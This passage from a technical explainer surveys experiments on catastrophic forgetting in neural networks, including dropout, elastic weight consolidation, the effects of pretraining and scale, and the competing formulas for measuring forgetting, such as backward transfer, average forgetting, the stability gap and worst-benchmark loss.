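Undoing the changes afterwards was much less effective than in the image networks. Removing the shared drift from the output embeddings of absent tokens recovered less than 5% of the forgetting. According to Han and colleagues, other changes to the same embeddings had partly compensated for the drift during training, so removing the drift alone left those changes with nothing to offset.

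## What did experiments on deep networks add?

The networks of 1989 and 1990 had a single middle layer, and most learned no more than a few dozen items. Deep networks have several middle layers, and by the 2010s they were learning to classify tens of thousands of images. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) wrote in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* that few researchers had studied forgetting since deep learning revived in 2006. One other study from 2013 had examined it, but that study tested only one pair of tasks and gave every network the same settings.

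### Dropout

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with two middle layers on an old task and then on a new one. They compared two training methods, ordinary gradient descent and dropout, and four activation functions, which are rules for turning the sum of a unit's inputs into an output. Dropout switches off a random selection of units each time the network sees an example, and here it switched off about half the middle units and a fifth of the inputs. It was meant to help networks generalize, not to prevent forgetting. For each of the eight combinations, the researchers tried 25 random choices of layer size, learning rate and other settings, so that no method would have an advantage because they were better at tuning it.

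The experiments used three pairs of tasks. In the first pair, both tasks were to read the ten digits, but the pixels were scrambled in a different order for each task. In the second, the network sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative, first for one type of product and then for another. In the third, one task used Amazon reviews and the other used images of two digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed the trade-off between stability and plasticity by plotting, for each method, the lowest error on the new task that any of its 25 networks reached at each level of error on the old task. Dropout performed best on all three pairs of tasks, but the ranking of the activation functions changed from pair to pair.

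Network size may explain part of dropout's advantage. Dropout usually works best in larger networks, and in a search for the best digit classifier, the best network with dropout had 56% more weights than the best one without it. But dropout still helped on the pair of tasks that combined reviews and digits, where the best networks with dropout were mostly smaller than those without it.

### Elastic weight consolidation

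Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the scrambled digits, now usually called permuted MNIST, in longer sequences of tasks. Each task applies its own fixed random rearrangement of the 784 pixels to every image. Their network's design did not take into account which pixels are neighbours, so every rearrangement was as hard to learn as the original.

With ordinary training, learning a second rearrangement damaged performance on the first, and further training and further tasks made the damage worse. An equal penalty on moving any weight preserved more of the first task, but the network could not then learn the second properly. Elastic weight consolidation makes the penalty depend on the weight:

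loss while learning B = loss on B + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of importance × (new weight − old weight)²

A weight's importance is an estimate of how sharply the loss on task A would rise if that weight moved, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. If λ is 1 and two weights each move by 0.2, a weight with an importance of 10 adds 0.2 to the loss, while one with an importance of 0.1 adds 0.002.

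With this penalty, the network learned three rearrangements in turn and still performed well on all of them. Over a longer sequence, its error grew only modestly, and it did better than a network trained ordinarily with dropout. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title as the original. They found that the penalty greatly reduced forgetting on permuted and rotated digits but made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

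Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained a network on sets of ten Atari games. They capped the score for each game at 1, about human level, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total never reached 1. With the penalty, the network learned to play several games, though not as well as ten separate networks would have. The conditions were easier than in the basic experiment, because the schedule returned to the same games several times and the network had a few weights reserved for each game. The method also underestimated the importance of some weights, since random changes to weights it rated as irrelevant still affected the score.

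### A different winner in each test

In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), Kemker, McClure and colleagues disputed the claim that such methods had solved the problem. They compared elastic weight consolidation with four other methods, using digits, photographs of 200 bird species and recordings of 100 kinds of sound. A pretrained network had already converted the photographs and recordings into lists of features, so the experiment tested only the learning that followed.

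In the permutation test, each new session rearranged the inputs. In the class-by-class test, the network learned half of the classes together and then the rest one at a time. In the third test, it learned the birds and then the sounds, or the reverse. The scores below compare the network's accuracy on everything learned so far with the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on all the data at once. A score of 1 means the two were equally accurate.

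| Method | Protection | Permuted inputs | Class by class | Change of modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 0.594 | 0.085 | 0.600 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalty on moving important weights | 0.586 | 0.087 | 0.913 |
| PathNet | Freezes the connections each task used | 0.706 | Not tested | 0.666 |
| GeppNet | Replays stored training data | 0.284 | 0.818 | 0.275 |
| Fixed expansion layer | Lets few units respond to each input | 0.234 | 0.347 | 0.453 |

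The fifth method, a variant of GeppNet with a short-term memory, scored slightly below GeppNet in every test.

Elastic weight consolidation was the best method when the modality changed, but it was almost useless for learning class by class. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias later found the same weakness with pairs of digits. Its results on permuted inputs also varied by dataset, which the average does not show. It beat ordinary training on digits and birds, but on sounds it scored 0.251 against ordinary training's 0.446.

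A low score in this table can reflect a failure to learn new tasks rather than forgetting. On permuted digits, GeppNet kept about 91% of the reference accuracy on the first arrangement but reached only 24% accuracy on new ones, which puts it at the stable end of the stability-plasticity continuum.

The methods also ran under unequal conditions. PathNet needed information about which session each test example came from, so Kemker and colleagues left it out of the class-by-class test. GeppNet stored all its training data and took up 190 megabytes for digits, compared with about 4 for elastic weight consolidation. The original experiments with elastic weight consolidation had used some stored data from earlier tasks to help limit forgetting, but Kemker and colleagues did not allow this.

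### Tuning with hindsight

Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A Comprehensive, Application-Oriented Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in DNNs*, object that Goodfellow's and Kirkpatrick's teams picked the best settings, such as the network's size, the learning rate and the strength of any penalty, after the networks had been through all the tasks. A robot that learns on the job can't do this because it doesn't know what it will have to learn next. It also may not have room to store old examples, even just to decide when to stop training.

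Pfülb and Gepperth chose each network's size and first learning rate from its performance on the first task alone, then trained the network on the second task for ten epochs. They used nine image datasets, with ten classes from each. In some tests, the network learned nine classes and then the tenth. In others, it learned five classes and then the remaining five, or the two tasks used two rearrangements of the pixels.

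The researchers recorded the highest accuracy on both tasks together during the second stage of training, and the accuracy at the end. Stopping at the highest point requires examples from the first task to test on. These are the two figures for MNIST digits. Where a test divided the classes in several ways, the figures come from the worst result.

| Test | Ordinary training | With dropout | Elastic weight consolidation |
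|---|---|---|---|
| Nine digits, then one | 88%, then 10% | 88%, then 10% | 99%, then 71% |
| Five digits, then five | 49%, then 48% | 49%, then 47% | 50%, then 31% |
| Two rearrangements | 99%, then 99% | 98%, then 98% | 100%, then 98% |

A network that recognises nine of the ten digits gets nearly 90% of the test right before it has learned anything about the tenth, so the 88% for ordinary training is less impressive than it looks. By the end of training, the ordinarily trained network scored 10%, as it would if it recognised only the new digit. Elastic weight consolidation reached 99%, but without old examples to show when to stop, training would have continued until accuracy fell to 71%. When the second task introduced five new digits, elastic weight consolidation finished below ordinary training.

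Dropout made almost no difference in these tests. In 2013, Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout improved the trade-off between performance on old and new tasks for the task pairs they chose, but it does not protect a network that has to learn new classes.

Hindsight may also have inflated the published results for incremental moment matching, a method that merges the weights of two networks, one trained on each task. Pfülb and Gepperth reached at most 84% accuracy with it on the five-and-five test with MNIST, much higher than with the other methods but lower than its inventors had reported. They attribute the difference to the inventors having started with a network design already known to suit digits.

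Pfülb and Gepperth's own procedure used some hindsight, since each score comes from the best of several learning rates tried on the second task. Their rules are also stricter than many developers need. A company that updates an image classifier can usually keep some of its old data, and they accept that a small stored sample could make both elastic weight consolidation and moment matching usable.

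### Why permuted digits are an easy test

Ordinary training, with no protection against forgetting, kept 99% accuracy over two rearrangements of the digits. Pfülb and Gepperth report that none of their networks forgot catastrophically in this test on any of the nine collections. They based this on the highest score during training. By the end of training, one type of network had fallen from 98% to 12% on photographs of fruit, but nearly all the others stayed accurate.

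The labels are probably the main reason. Every rearrangement contains all ten digits, so the second task trains the network on all ten answers, and the network never has to distinguish digits it has not seen together. When the new data contain only 9s, by contrast, the network can reduce its loss by outputting "9" for every input.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that when they rearranged most of the image, their network used largely different weights for each task in the layers near the input but shared weights between tasks near the output. Rearranging the pixels did not change which digit an image represented, so the later layers could serve both tasks.

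Spare capacity helps too. Northeastern University's *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks in the Overparameterized Regime* reports that enlarging a plain network improved its results on permuted digits about as much as leading continual learning methods did.

Performance on permuted digits is a poor guide to how a method will cope with new classes. In Kemker's comparison, elastic weight consolidation scored 0.746 on permuted digits and 0.133 when the digits arrived class by class. The permuted-digits test still has some value, because longer sequences do cause forgetting, as Kirkpatrick's and Kemker's experiments show. The 2025 replication confirms the original claim only for the easier kind of test.

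### Pretraining and size

The networks trained on digits all started with random weights. By the early 2020s, developers were more often starting with a network already trained on a large, general dataset, and this affected forgetting more than many of the methods designed to prevent it.

Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, compared two copies of the same image network, one starting from random weights and one pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Before pretraining, they removed 267 ImageNet classes that resembled the later tasks, so that the pretrained copy would not already have learned them. They then trained both copies on a sequence of tasks and, at test time, supplied the identity of the task each image came from. They measured forgetting as the average drop, in percentage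 points, from each earlier task's best accuracy to its final accuracy.

| Sequence of tasks | Random start | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| 50 classes of small photographs, in five tasks | 23.7 | 7.1 |
| 100 classes of small photographs, in 20 tasks | 39.1 | 13.8 |
| Five different collections of images | 51.5 | 38.3 |

Pretraining removed about 70% of the forgetting in the first sequence but only 26% in the last, which mixed photographs of objects with digits, letters and clothing. Elastic weight consolidation made almost no difference on that last sequence, where forgetting with it was still 50.1 points from a random start and 38.8 points with pretraining.

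Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, tested how a network's size affects forgetting. They pretrained networks on about 14 million images, then trained them on five classes of small photographs, such as cats and aeroplanes, then on five others. The smallest vision transformer, with 5.7 million weights, lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five classes. The largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than 0.5%. In earlier experiments on similar tasks, an image network without pretraining had lost nearly 40%, which fell to 20% with elastic weight consolidation.

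The benefit held over longer sequences of tasks. When the largest transformer learned 100 classes in ten stages, it lost an average of 1.8% per task and never more than 2.9%. The benefit also held with less pretraining data. A medium-sized transformer pretrained on a sixteenth of the images lost only about 3% in the two-task test.

Pretrained networks also learn the first task better, which might have made the comparison unfair. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore stopped training the pretrained networks on the first task once their accuracy matched that of networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot much less.

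The networks that Ramasesh and colleagues trained from scratch forgot about as much with 63 million weights as with 14 million. But in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) report that a network's width has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting. The two findings may be compatible, because Ramasesh and colleagues enlarged those networks by adding layers, without making them wider. Together with the gains from larger networks on permuted digits, this suggests that the benefit of size depends on how a network is enlarged and what it has to learn.

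One of two proposed explanations for the effect of pretraining is that it reduces the overlap between a network's representations of different classes. Ramasesh and colleagues found less overlap in pretrained networks, with an average of 0.466 in one network compared with 0.907 in the same design trained from scratch. Larger pretrained networks had even less overlap. This fits the account of interference in the previous section, but it is only a correlation.

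Mehta and colleagues instead point to the shape of the loss. Once a network has learned a task, the gradient for that task is close to zero, so the damage from later movement depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves:

rise in old loss ≤ ½ × largest curvature × (distance the weights move)², approximately

Pretrained and randomly started networks moved about equally far during later training, but loss on the earlier tasks rose much less in the pretrained ones. A training method that seeks out flatter regions of the loss reduced forgetting over the five different collections from 51.5 to 40.6 points with a random start and from 38.3 to 25.6 with pretraining. However, the measured sharpness of the pretrained networks was already very low and did not fall, so flatness as measured here can't account for the whole improvement.

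Both studies mainly tested how well the networks remembered tasks they had learned after pretraining. Ramasesh and colleagues also tested the pretraining task, which had about 26,000 categories, and found severe losses. After training on photographs of house numbers, the largest transformer's accuracy on the original categories fell from 47.7% to 30.2%, and the smallest one's from 27.2% to 0.9%. The accuracy of the largest of the other networks, a convolutional one with 63 million weights, fell from 44.6% to 0.3%. Training on the small photographs, which are more like the pretraining images, did less harm. A network can therefore remember a recent task almost perfectly while losing most of what it learned in pretraining.

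### Repeated updates to a multimodal model

*Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues, 2026) supports some of these findings and complicates the rest. It studies a much larger model, Janus-Pro-7B, which has about seven billion weights and can both answer questions about images and generate images. The researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

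Colasurdo and colleagues trained a language model on Welsh, which it barely knew, and reduced its perplexity on unseen Welsh text from 40.7 to 9.6. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On four standard tests, none of the abilities they had left untrained got measurably worse. This agrees with the earlier finding that large pretrained networks can learn a new task with little forgetting, although a single model can't show whether size is the reason.

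Then they trained the Welsh version to generate images in an anime style. Its perplexity rose to 4,634 on Welsh and from 12 to 230 on general English, and when asked to continue an English sentence, it produced only blank space. The same image training had done almost no harm to the original model's English. The model collapsed in the same way when they repeated the sequence with medical text in place of Welsh.

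Ramasesh and colleagues had seen no such collapse over ten tasks, but all of their tasks involved classifying similar photographs. Here training switched from text to images, and the loss during image training placed no constraint on the model's text. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth still left Welsh perplexity at 669. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's text predictions kept general English perplexity at 13.5, slightly better than before any fine-tuning, and did not impair the new image style. The penalty could not protect Welsh in the same way, because the original model had never been good at Welsh, and Welsh perplexity still rose to 169.

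Without that penalty, a third round of training, on medical text, brought general English back to normal, but Welsh returned only to 40.8, almost exactly its level before the model was trained on any Welsh.

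## How is forgetting measured between tasks?

Researchers have measured forgetting in several ways. Pfülb and Gepperth reported the accuracy at the end of training, Mehta and colleagues reported the drop from each task's best accuracy, and Kemker and colleagues compared each network with one trained on all the data at once. Most of these measures are calculated from the same kind of table of test results, but they can give quite different figures for the same table.

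### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, noted that most studies of task sequences reported only the average performance across all tasks. They proposed testing the network on every task each time it finished training on one. The results form an accuracy matrix, R, in which R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

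| | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The diagonal (0.90, 0.92, 0.90) contains the accuracy on each task right after the network trained on it. Entries below the diagonal are for tasks the network learned earlier, and those above are for tasks it has not yet trained on.

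Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, here (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.767. It increases with both learning and retention but does not separate them.

Backward transfer, or BWT, measures how later training changed the accuracy on earlier tasks. If there are T tasks,

BWT = average of [R(T,i) − R(i,i)] over every task i except the last

In the example, accuracy changed by −0.10 on task 1 and by −0.32 on task 2, so BWT is −0.21. A negative value means forgetting, and a positive one means that learning later tasks improved accuracy on earlier ones. The calculation needs no other network for comparison.

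Forward transfer rewards a network for doing well on a task before training on it:

forward transfer = average of [R(i−1,i) − b(i)] over every task i except the first

Here b(i) is the network's accuracy on task i with its random starting weights. If b(i) is 0.10 for both later tasks, forward transfer is (0.00 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.005, which is almost zero. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected little forward transfer in their experiments, where the only description of a task was its number.

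### Measuring from the peak

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measured the drop from the best accuracy the network had reached on a task, whenever it reached it:

average forgetting (AF) = average of [best earlier accuracy on task j − R(T,j)] over every task j except the last

Accuracy on task 1 peaked at 0.94 after training on task 2, so the drop on task 1 is 0.14 under AF and 0.10 under BWT. The drop on task 2 is 0.32 under both. The average drop is 0.23 under AF and 0.21 under BWT, and the difference is entirely due to the late peak on task 1.

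Chaudhry and colleagues argue that BWT misses changes between the end of training on a task and the final measurement, such as an improvement that the network later loses. AF includes these, and is never smaller than the loss shown by BWT, because the peak can't be lower than the accuracy right after training. But the peak is the highest of several measurements, so noise can raise it, especially in longer sequences, which have more measurements. If accuracy on a task goes from 0.90 to 0.91 and back to 0.90, BWT shows no change on that task and AF shows a loss of 0.01, which may be only noise.

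Both measures also depend on which answers the network has to choose between. In the class-incremental setting, the list of possible answers grows with each task. A program that learns nothing and guesses at random among the digits introduced so far scores 50% on the first pair of digits at first, but only 10% once all five pairs have been introduced. Its BWT over the five pairs is −0.16, even though it learned nothing that it could forget. Task-incremental tests avoid this by naming the task, but Chaudhry and colleagues point out that if a task contains only one class, its name gives away the answer.

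### Comparing with another network

BWT and AF do not show whether the network learned each task as well as it could have. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore added a measure of intransigence, the inability to learn new tasks:

intransigence on task k = accuracy of a reference network on task k − R(k,k)

The reference network trains on the data from tasks 1 to k together. If it always reaches 0.95 in the example, intransigence is 0.03 on task 2 and 0.05 on task 3. Lower is better, and a negative value means that learning the tasks in sequence worked better than learning them together. Chaudhry and colleagues allow for an approximation when training a reference network for every stage would take too much compute.

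Kemker and colleagues used three scores, each an average over the tests that follow tasks 2 to T:

- Ω_base = average of [accuracy on the first task ÷ ideal accuracy]
- Ω_new = average of [accuracy on the newest task]
- Ω_all = average of [accuracy on everything learned so far ÷ ideal accuracy]

The ideal accuracy is that of a network trained on all the data at once and tested on the first task. If this accuracy is 0.95 and the three test sets are the same size, then in the example Ω_base is 0.916, Ω_new is 0.910 and Ω_all is 0.893.

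Ω_base measures only how well a network retains its first task. The fall from 0.92 to 0.60 on task 2 is the largest in the matrix, but it does not affect Ω_base. Ω_new measures only how well the network learns new tasks. In Kemker's class-by-class test on digits, ordinary training scored a perfect 1.000 on Ω_new but 0.060 on Ω_base. Ω_all, the score used in the earlier comparison of methods, combines learning and retention, but it averages over the whole sequence, so good early results can partly hide a late collapse. In the example, the final test alone would give 0.807.

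A further difficulty is that tasks differ in how easy they are to guess, as the three versions of the digit test did. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, allowed for this with a forgetting ratio:

forgetting ratio = (accuracy − guessing accuracy) ÷ (joint accuracy − guessing accuracy) − 1

The joint accuracy comes from a network trained together on all the tasks so far, and the guessing accuracy comes from a random classifier that uses information about the task's classes. A ratio of 0 means the network is as good as the joint one, and −1 means it is no better than guessing. With a joint accuracy of 0.95 and a guessing accuracy of 0.10, the final ratios in the example are −0.18, −0.41 and −0.06, with an average of −0.22.

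The −0.06 for task 3 can't be due to forgetting, because the network hasn't trained on anything else since. It reflects the gap between 0.90 and 0.95, which arose because the network didn't fully learn the task. The forgetting ratio therefore measures the total shortfall from joint training, whatever its cause.

### Learning little and forgetting little

A network can't forget a task it never learned, so BWT and AF can be zero even when a network has learned little. If it scored 0.30 on every task, both right after training on that task and at the end, BWT and AF would be zero, the same as for a network that learned every task and retained it.

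Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared methods on 20 tasks, each with 1,000 images of digits rotated by a different angle. One comparison method gave each task its own small network, with a twentieth as many hidden units as the ordinary network. These networks could not interfere with one another, and backward transfer (BWT) was zero to two decimal places. But after one epoch per task, their average accuracy was 56%, compared with 83% for a single network trained on all the tasks shuffled together.

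The same experiment shows how BWT can get worse partly because a network has learned more. With one epoch per task, a single network trained on the tasks in sequence finished with an average accuracy of 0.53 and a BWT of −0.08. With five epochs, the figures were 0.43 and −0.40, which looks like five times as much forgetting. The two published numbers are enough to work out how well the network had learned each task in the first place:

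average accuracy right after training = final average accuracy − BWT × (T − 1) / T

This gives about 0.61 with one epoch and 0.81 with five. The gap between initial and final accuracy widened by about 30 percentage points, of which 20 came from better learning and 10 from lower final accuracy. BWT alone therefore makes the harm from more training look much larger than it was.

Serrà and colleagues found a similar problem with PathNet, which Kemker and colleagues had also tested, and with progressive neural networks. Both methods reserve separate parts of the network for each task, so they cannot forget, and their BWT would be zero. The researchers trained networks of matched size on eight image collections, in ten random orders. After all eight tasks, the average forgetting ratio was −0.17 for PathNet and −0.11 for progressive networks. PathNet learned the first task properly but had increasing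 trouble with later ones, while progressive networks had trouble with the early tasks and then improved.

Those experiments also showed that results from two tasks may not hold for longer sequences. Learning without forgetting, a method that trains a network to keep reproducing its old outputs, had a ratio of −0.14 after two tasks, better than the −0.20 of ordinary training with dropout. After eight tasks, its ratio was −0.80, worse than the −0.66 of ordinary training.

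### One name, several formulas

Papers sometimes use these names for different quantities. In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested networks on photographs uploaded between 2004 and 2014. The network learned the same 11 classes, such as cameras and buses, in each of ten successive periods. Their "backward transfer" is the average of all the accuracies below the diagonal, with nothing subtracted. With elastic weight consolidation it was 76.5%, almost the same as the average accuracy right after training, which was 76.6%. Under the original definition, a backward transfer of 76.5% would mean that accuracy on earlier periods had risen by 76.5 percentage points.

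Lin and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that the formula differs from earlier work, and say they chose it because it is simple and matches their version of forward transfer. They also say that the average of the diagonal is what Lopez-Paz and Ranzato call average accuracy, but Lopez-Paz and Ranzato average the bottom row. In the three-task example, the diagonal averages 0.907 and the bottom row averages 0.767.

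*FreeMOCA* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks that classify malicious software, calculates BWT by subtracting the accuracy right after training from later accuracy, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato do, but averages over every later test instead of using only the last one. It defines forgetting as the size of BWT when BWT is negative, and as zero otherwise. Several of the published results do not fit this definition. For elastic weight consolidation on Windows malware, the paper reports a BWT of −0.406, so forgetting should be 0.406, but it is given as 0.448. Another method has a positive BWT of 0.014 on Android malware, so its forgetting should be zero, but it is given as 0.059. A different formula may have produced some of the numbers.

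Even a citation does not settle which formula a paper uses. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, credit their measure of average forgetting to Chaudhry and colleagues, but they calculate the drop from the accuracy right after training and not from the peak. These are the values that each version gives for the three-task example:

| Name | Source | Quantity averaged | Value |
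|---|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | Final accuracy minus accuracy right after training | −0.21 |
| Backward transfer | Asadi and colleagues | Accuracy at each later test minus accuracy right after training | −0.13 |
| Backward transfer | Lin and colleagues | Accuracy at each later test | 0.78 |
| Average forgetting | Chaudhry and colleagues | Best earlier accuracy minus final accuracy | 0.23 |
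| Average forgetting | De Lange and colleagues | Accuracy right after training minus final accuracy | 0.21 |

### The stability gap

The matrix has one row per task, so it doesn't show what happens while the network is learning the next task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested adding rows by testing more often, and De Lange and colleagues later tested networks after every gradient step.

De Lange and colleagues first tested replay from a small store of old examples. Each time a new task began, accuracy on the first task fell steeply and then partly recovered before the new task ended. They call this temporary drop the stability gap. Tests run only at the end of each task had not detected it.

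To measure it, they defined min-ACC. For each earlier task, it takes the lowest accuracy at any test since the network finished training on that task, then averages these minimums. A second measure, worst-case accuracy or WC-ACC, combines min-ACC with the current accuracy on the newest of k tasks:

WC-ACC = (1/k) × accuracy on the newest task + (1 − 1/k) × min-ACC

At the end of a task, WC-ACC can't be higher than ordinary average accuracy. With only the end-of-task tests in the three-task example, min-ACC is (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.70 and WC-ACC is 0.767, the same as average accuracy. If more frequent tests had shown brief drops to 0.20 on task 1 and 0.30 on task 2, min-ACC would be 0.25 and WC-ACC would be 0.467. BWT would still be −0.21, because it is calculated from the same end-of-task tests as before.

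The real drops were even deeper. In one experiment, a network with replay learned 100 classes of photographs in 20 tasks. It finished with an average accuracy of 32.9%, and accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 32.3 percentage points since the end of their own training. The worst-case results depended on how often De Lange and colleagues tested it:

| Gradient steps between tests | Min-ACC | WC-ACC |
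|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.6% | 7.1% |

On average, then, accuracy on an earlier task fell to 0.5% at its lowest, below the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. Nearly all of the 4.1% for WC-ACC comes from the newest task. Noise makes the lowest of many readings somewhat too low, but it can't explain drops this large.

De Lange and colleagues also measured how suddenly accuracy fell. Their measure, windowed forgetting, is the largest drop within a fixed number of successive tests, averaged over tasks. When they tested after every step, the largest drop within ten tests averaged 56.6 percentage points. Windowed forgetting does not depend on task boundaries, so researchers can also use it when the data change without clear ones.

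Besides replay, the gap appeared with elastic weight consolidation and with methods that preserve a network's old outputs or constrain its gradients. It occurred in task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental tests. In a controlled experiment with rotated digits, it grew as the tasks became less alike. De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by separating the gradient into a part that serves the new task and a part that protects the old ones. The protective part may act late because an old example has almost no gradient until the network's answer to it has begun to get worse, as in the small network worked by hand earlier.

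The gap matters more when people use a network while it is still learning, because the network could fail badly for a short time after its data change. If a developer releases only the finished model, users never encounter the temporary drop. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the incoming data could cause such failures deliberately.

### The worst benchmark

Averaging over tasks can hide a permanent loss as well as a temporary one. Developers of large models usually test them on a set of benchmarks and often report the mean result. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, examined what this mean concealed in Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images. They trained models with two, four and eight billion weights on one narrow subject at a time, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it produces itself. They then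 tested each model on ten general benchmarks and calculated the relative change on each:

relative change = (score after − score before) ÷ score before

In 20 of the 68 runs where the model had learned the new subject well enough, it lost more than 20% on its worst benchmark even though its mean change across benchmarks was better than −5%, which would normally count as very little forgetting.

One run trained the smallest model on a navigation task and raised its accuracy there from 3.5% to 70.8%. The mean relative change on the ten general benchmarks was +0.4%. The table below lists the benchmarks from the largest loss to the largest gain. The last column shows what Kumar and colleagues call the worst-k curve, the average change over the k worst benchmarks, so each entry averages the changes in its own row and all the rows above it.

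| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative change | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBenchQA | 82.5 | 49.1 | −40.5% | −40.5% |
| DocVQA | 68.6 | 59.4 | −13.4% | −26.9% |
| RealWorldQA | 58.4 | 52.5 | −10.1% | −21.3% |
| CharXiv (descriptive) | 60.8 | 57.4 | −5.6% | −17.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 48.4 | 48.7 | +0.6% | −13.8% |
| CharXiv (reasoning) | 28.0 | 28.8 | +2.9% | −11.0% |
| MathVerse | 37.4 | 42.7 | +14.2% | −7.4% |
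| MathVista | 56.0 | 64.2 | +14.6% | −4.7% |
| MathVision | 21.1 | 24.3 | +15.2% | −2.5% |
| MMStar | 46.7 | 59.0 | +26.3% | +0.4% |

The model had become much worse at counting objects in pictures, but gains on mathematics and general questions cancelled the loss. This was partly because the changes were measured relative to starting scores, which gives more weight to benchmarks where those scores were low. A gain of 3.2 points on MathVision therefore counts nearly three times as much as a loss of 3.4 points on the descriptive CharXiv questions. When measured in percentage points instead, the ten scores fell by an average of 2.2.

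The worst benchmark varied between runs, so checking one sensitive benchmark every time would not solve the problem. Seven of the ten benchmarks were the worst in at least one run, and the most frequent, CountBenchQA, was the worst in only 32% of runs. In one run with elastic weight consolidation, the model's score on DocVQA, which tests document reading, fell from 64.4 to 3.8, a drop that a researcher checking only CountBenchQA would have missed.

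Kumar and colleagues also had to account for models that forget little because they have learned little. Without weight decay, which steadily pulls weights towards zero, a model trained with the same reinforcement learning method kept its CountBenchQA score at 80.7 but reached only 34.4% on navigation. They excluded such runs from the main comparison if the gain on the new subject was less than 80% of the median gain for the standard reinforcement learning methods.

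The worst of ten results is likely to look bad partly by chance, so small losses at that end of the curve mean little. The fall on CountBenchQA in the table is far too large to be explained by chance, since the uncertainty on each score was about four points. Another navigation run had a mean change of +4.7%, but its score on the reasoning questions in CharXiv fell by 27.9%, from 28.0 to 20.2. The uncertainty on each of those scores was 2.8 points, so this is weaker evidence of a real loss. The worst-k curve is also calculated from the net change on each benchmark, in which newly correct answers can cancel newly wrong ones.

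## How is the forgetting of a single training example counted?

Toneva and colleagues tracked each training example separately during one ordinary training run, so in their counts a newly correct answer on one example can't cancel a newly wrong answer on another.

### Learning events and forgetting events

A forgetting event is a change from right to wrong between successive checks, and a learning event is a change from wrong to right. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and gets it right at every later check. An example the network never gets right also has no forgetting events, but Toneva and colleagues do not call it unforgettable. When they rank examples, they treat it as forgotten infinitely often.

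Their algorithm stores two things for each example: its last result, which starts as "wrong", and its number of forgetting events, which starts at zero. It then repeats these steps until training ends:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Check whether the network classifies each of them correctly.
3. If an example's last result was right and the new one is wrong, add one to its count.
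4. Replace the last result with the new one.
5. Take a gradient step on the batch.

The check comes before the gradient step that uses the example, so the network has not just been trained on it. One of the datasets used was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With batches of 128, about 390 gradient steps separate two checks of the same photograph, and only one of those steps uses it.

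Suppose an example has this record over ten epochs, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The record has three learning events, at epochs 2, 5 and 10, and two forgetting events, at epochs 4 and 8. Because every record starts at "wrong", an example that ends up right always has one more learning event than forgetting events. The final answer therefore shows only the difference between the two counts, so an example forgotten twice looks the same at the end as one never forgotten.

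If we had checked only at epochs 2, 5 and 10, the network would have classified the example correctly each time, and we would have called it unforgettable. Checking less often can miss forgetting events but can't add false ones, because a network that is right at one check and wrong at the next must have forgotten the example at least once in between. The same is true of checking once per epoch. The full definition compares the network's answers after every gradient step, but testing all 50,000 photographs that often would take far too much computation, so the published counts are lower bounds.

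How often to check matters most when a network learns quickly. In *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023) fine-tuned a small version of BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The model learned so fast that most examples had no forgetting events, so they had to check the entire training set every 50 gradient steps to get a useful count.

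### How many examples are never forgotten?

Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events in several image collections. The table also shows how much of each collection they could remove, starting with the least forgotten images, before a network retrained from scratch did noticeably worse on test images.

| Collection | Unforgettable | Removable |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 91.7% | 80% |
| MNIST with scrambled pixels | 75.3% | 50% |
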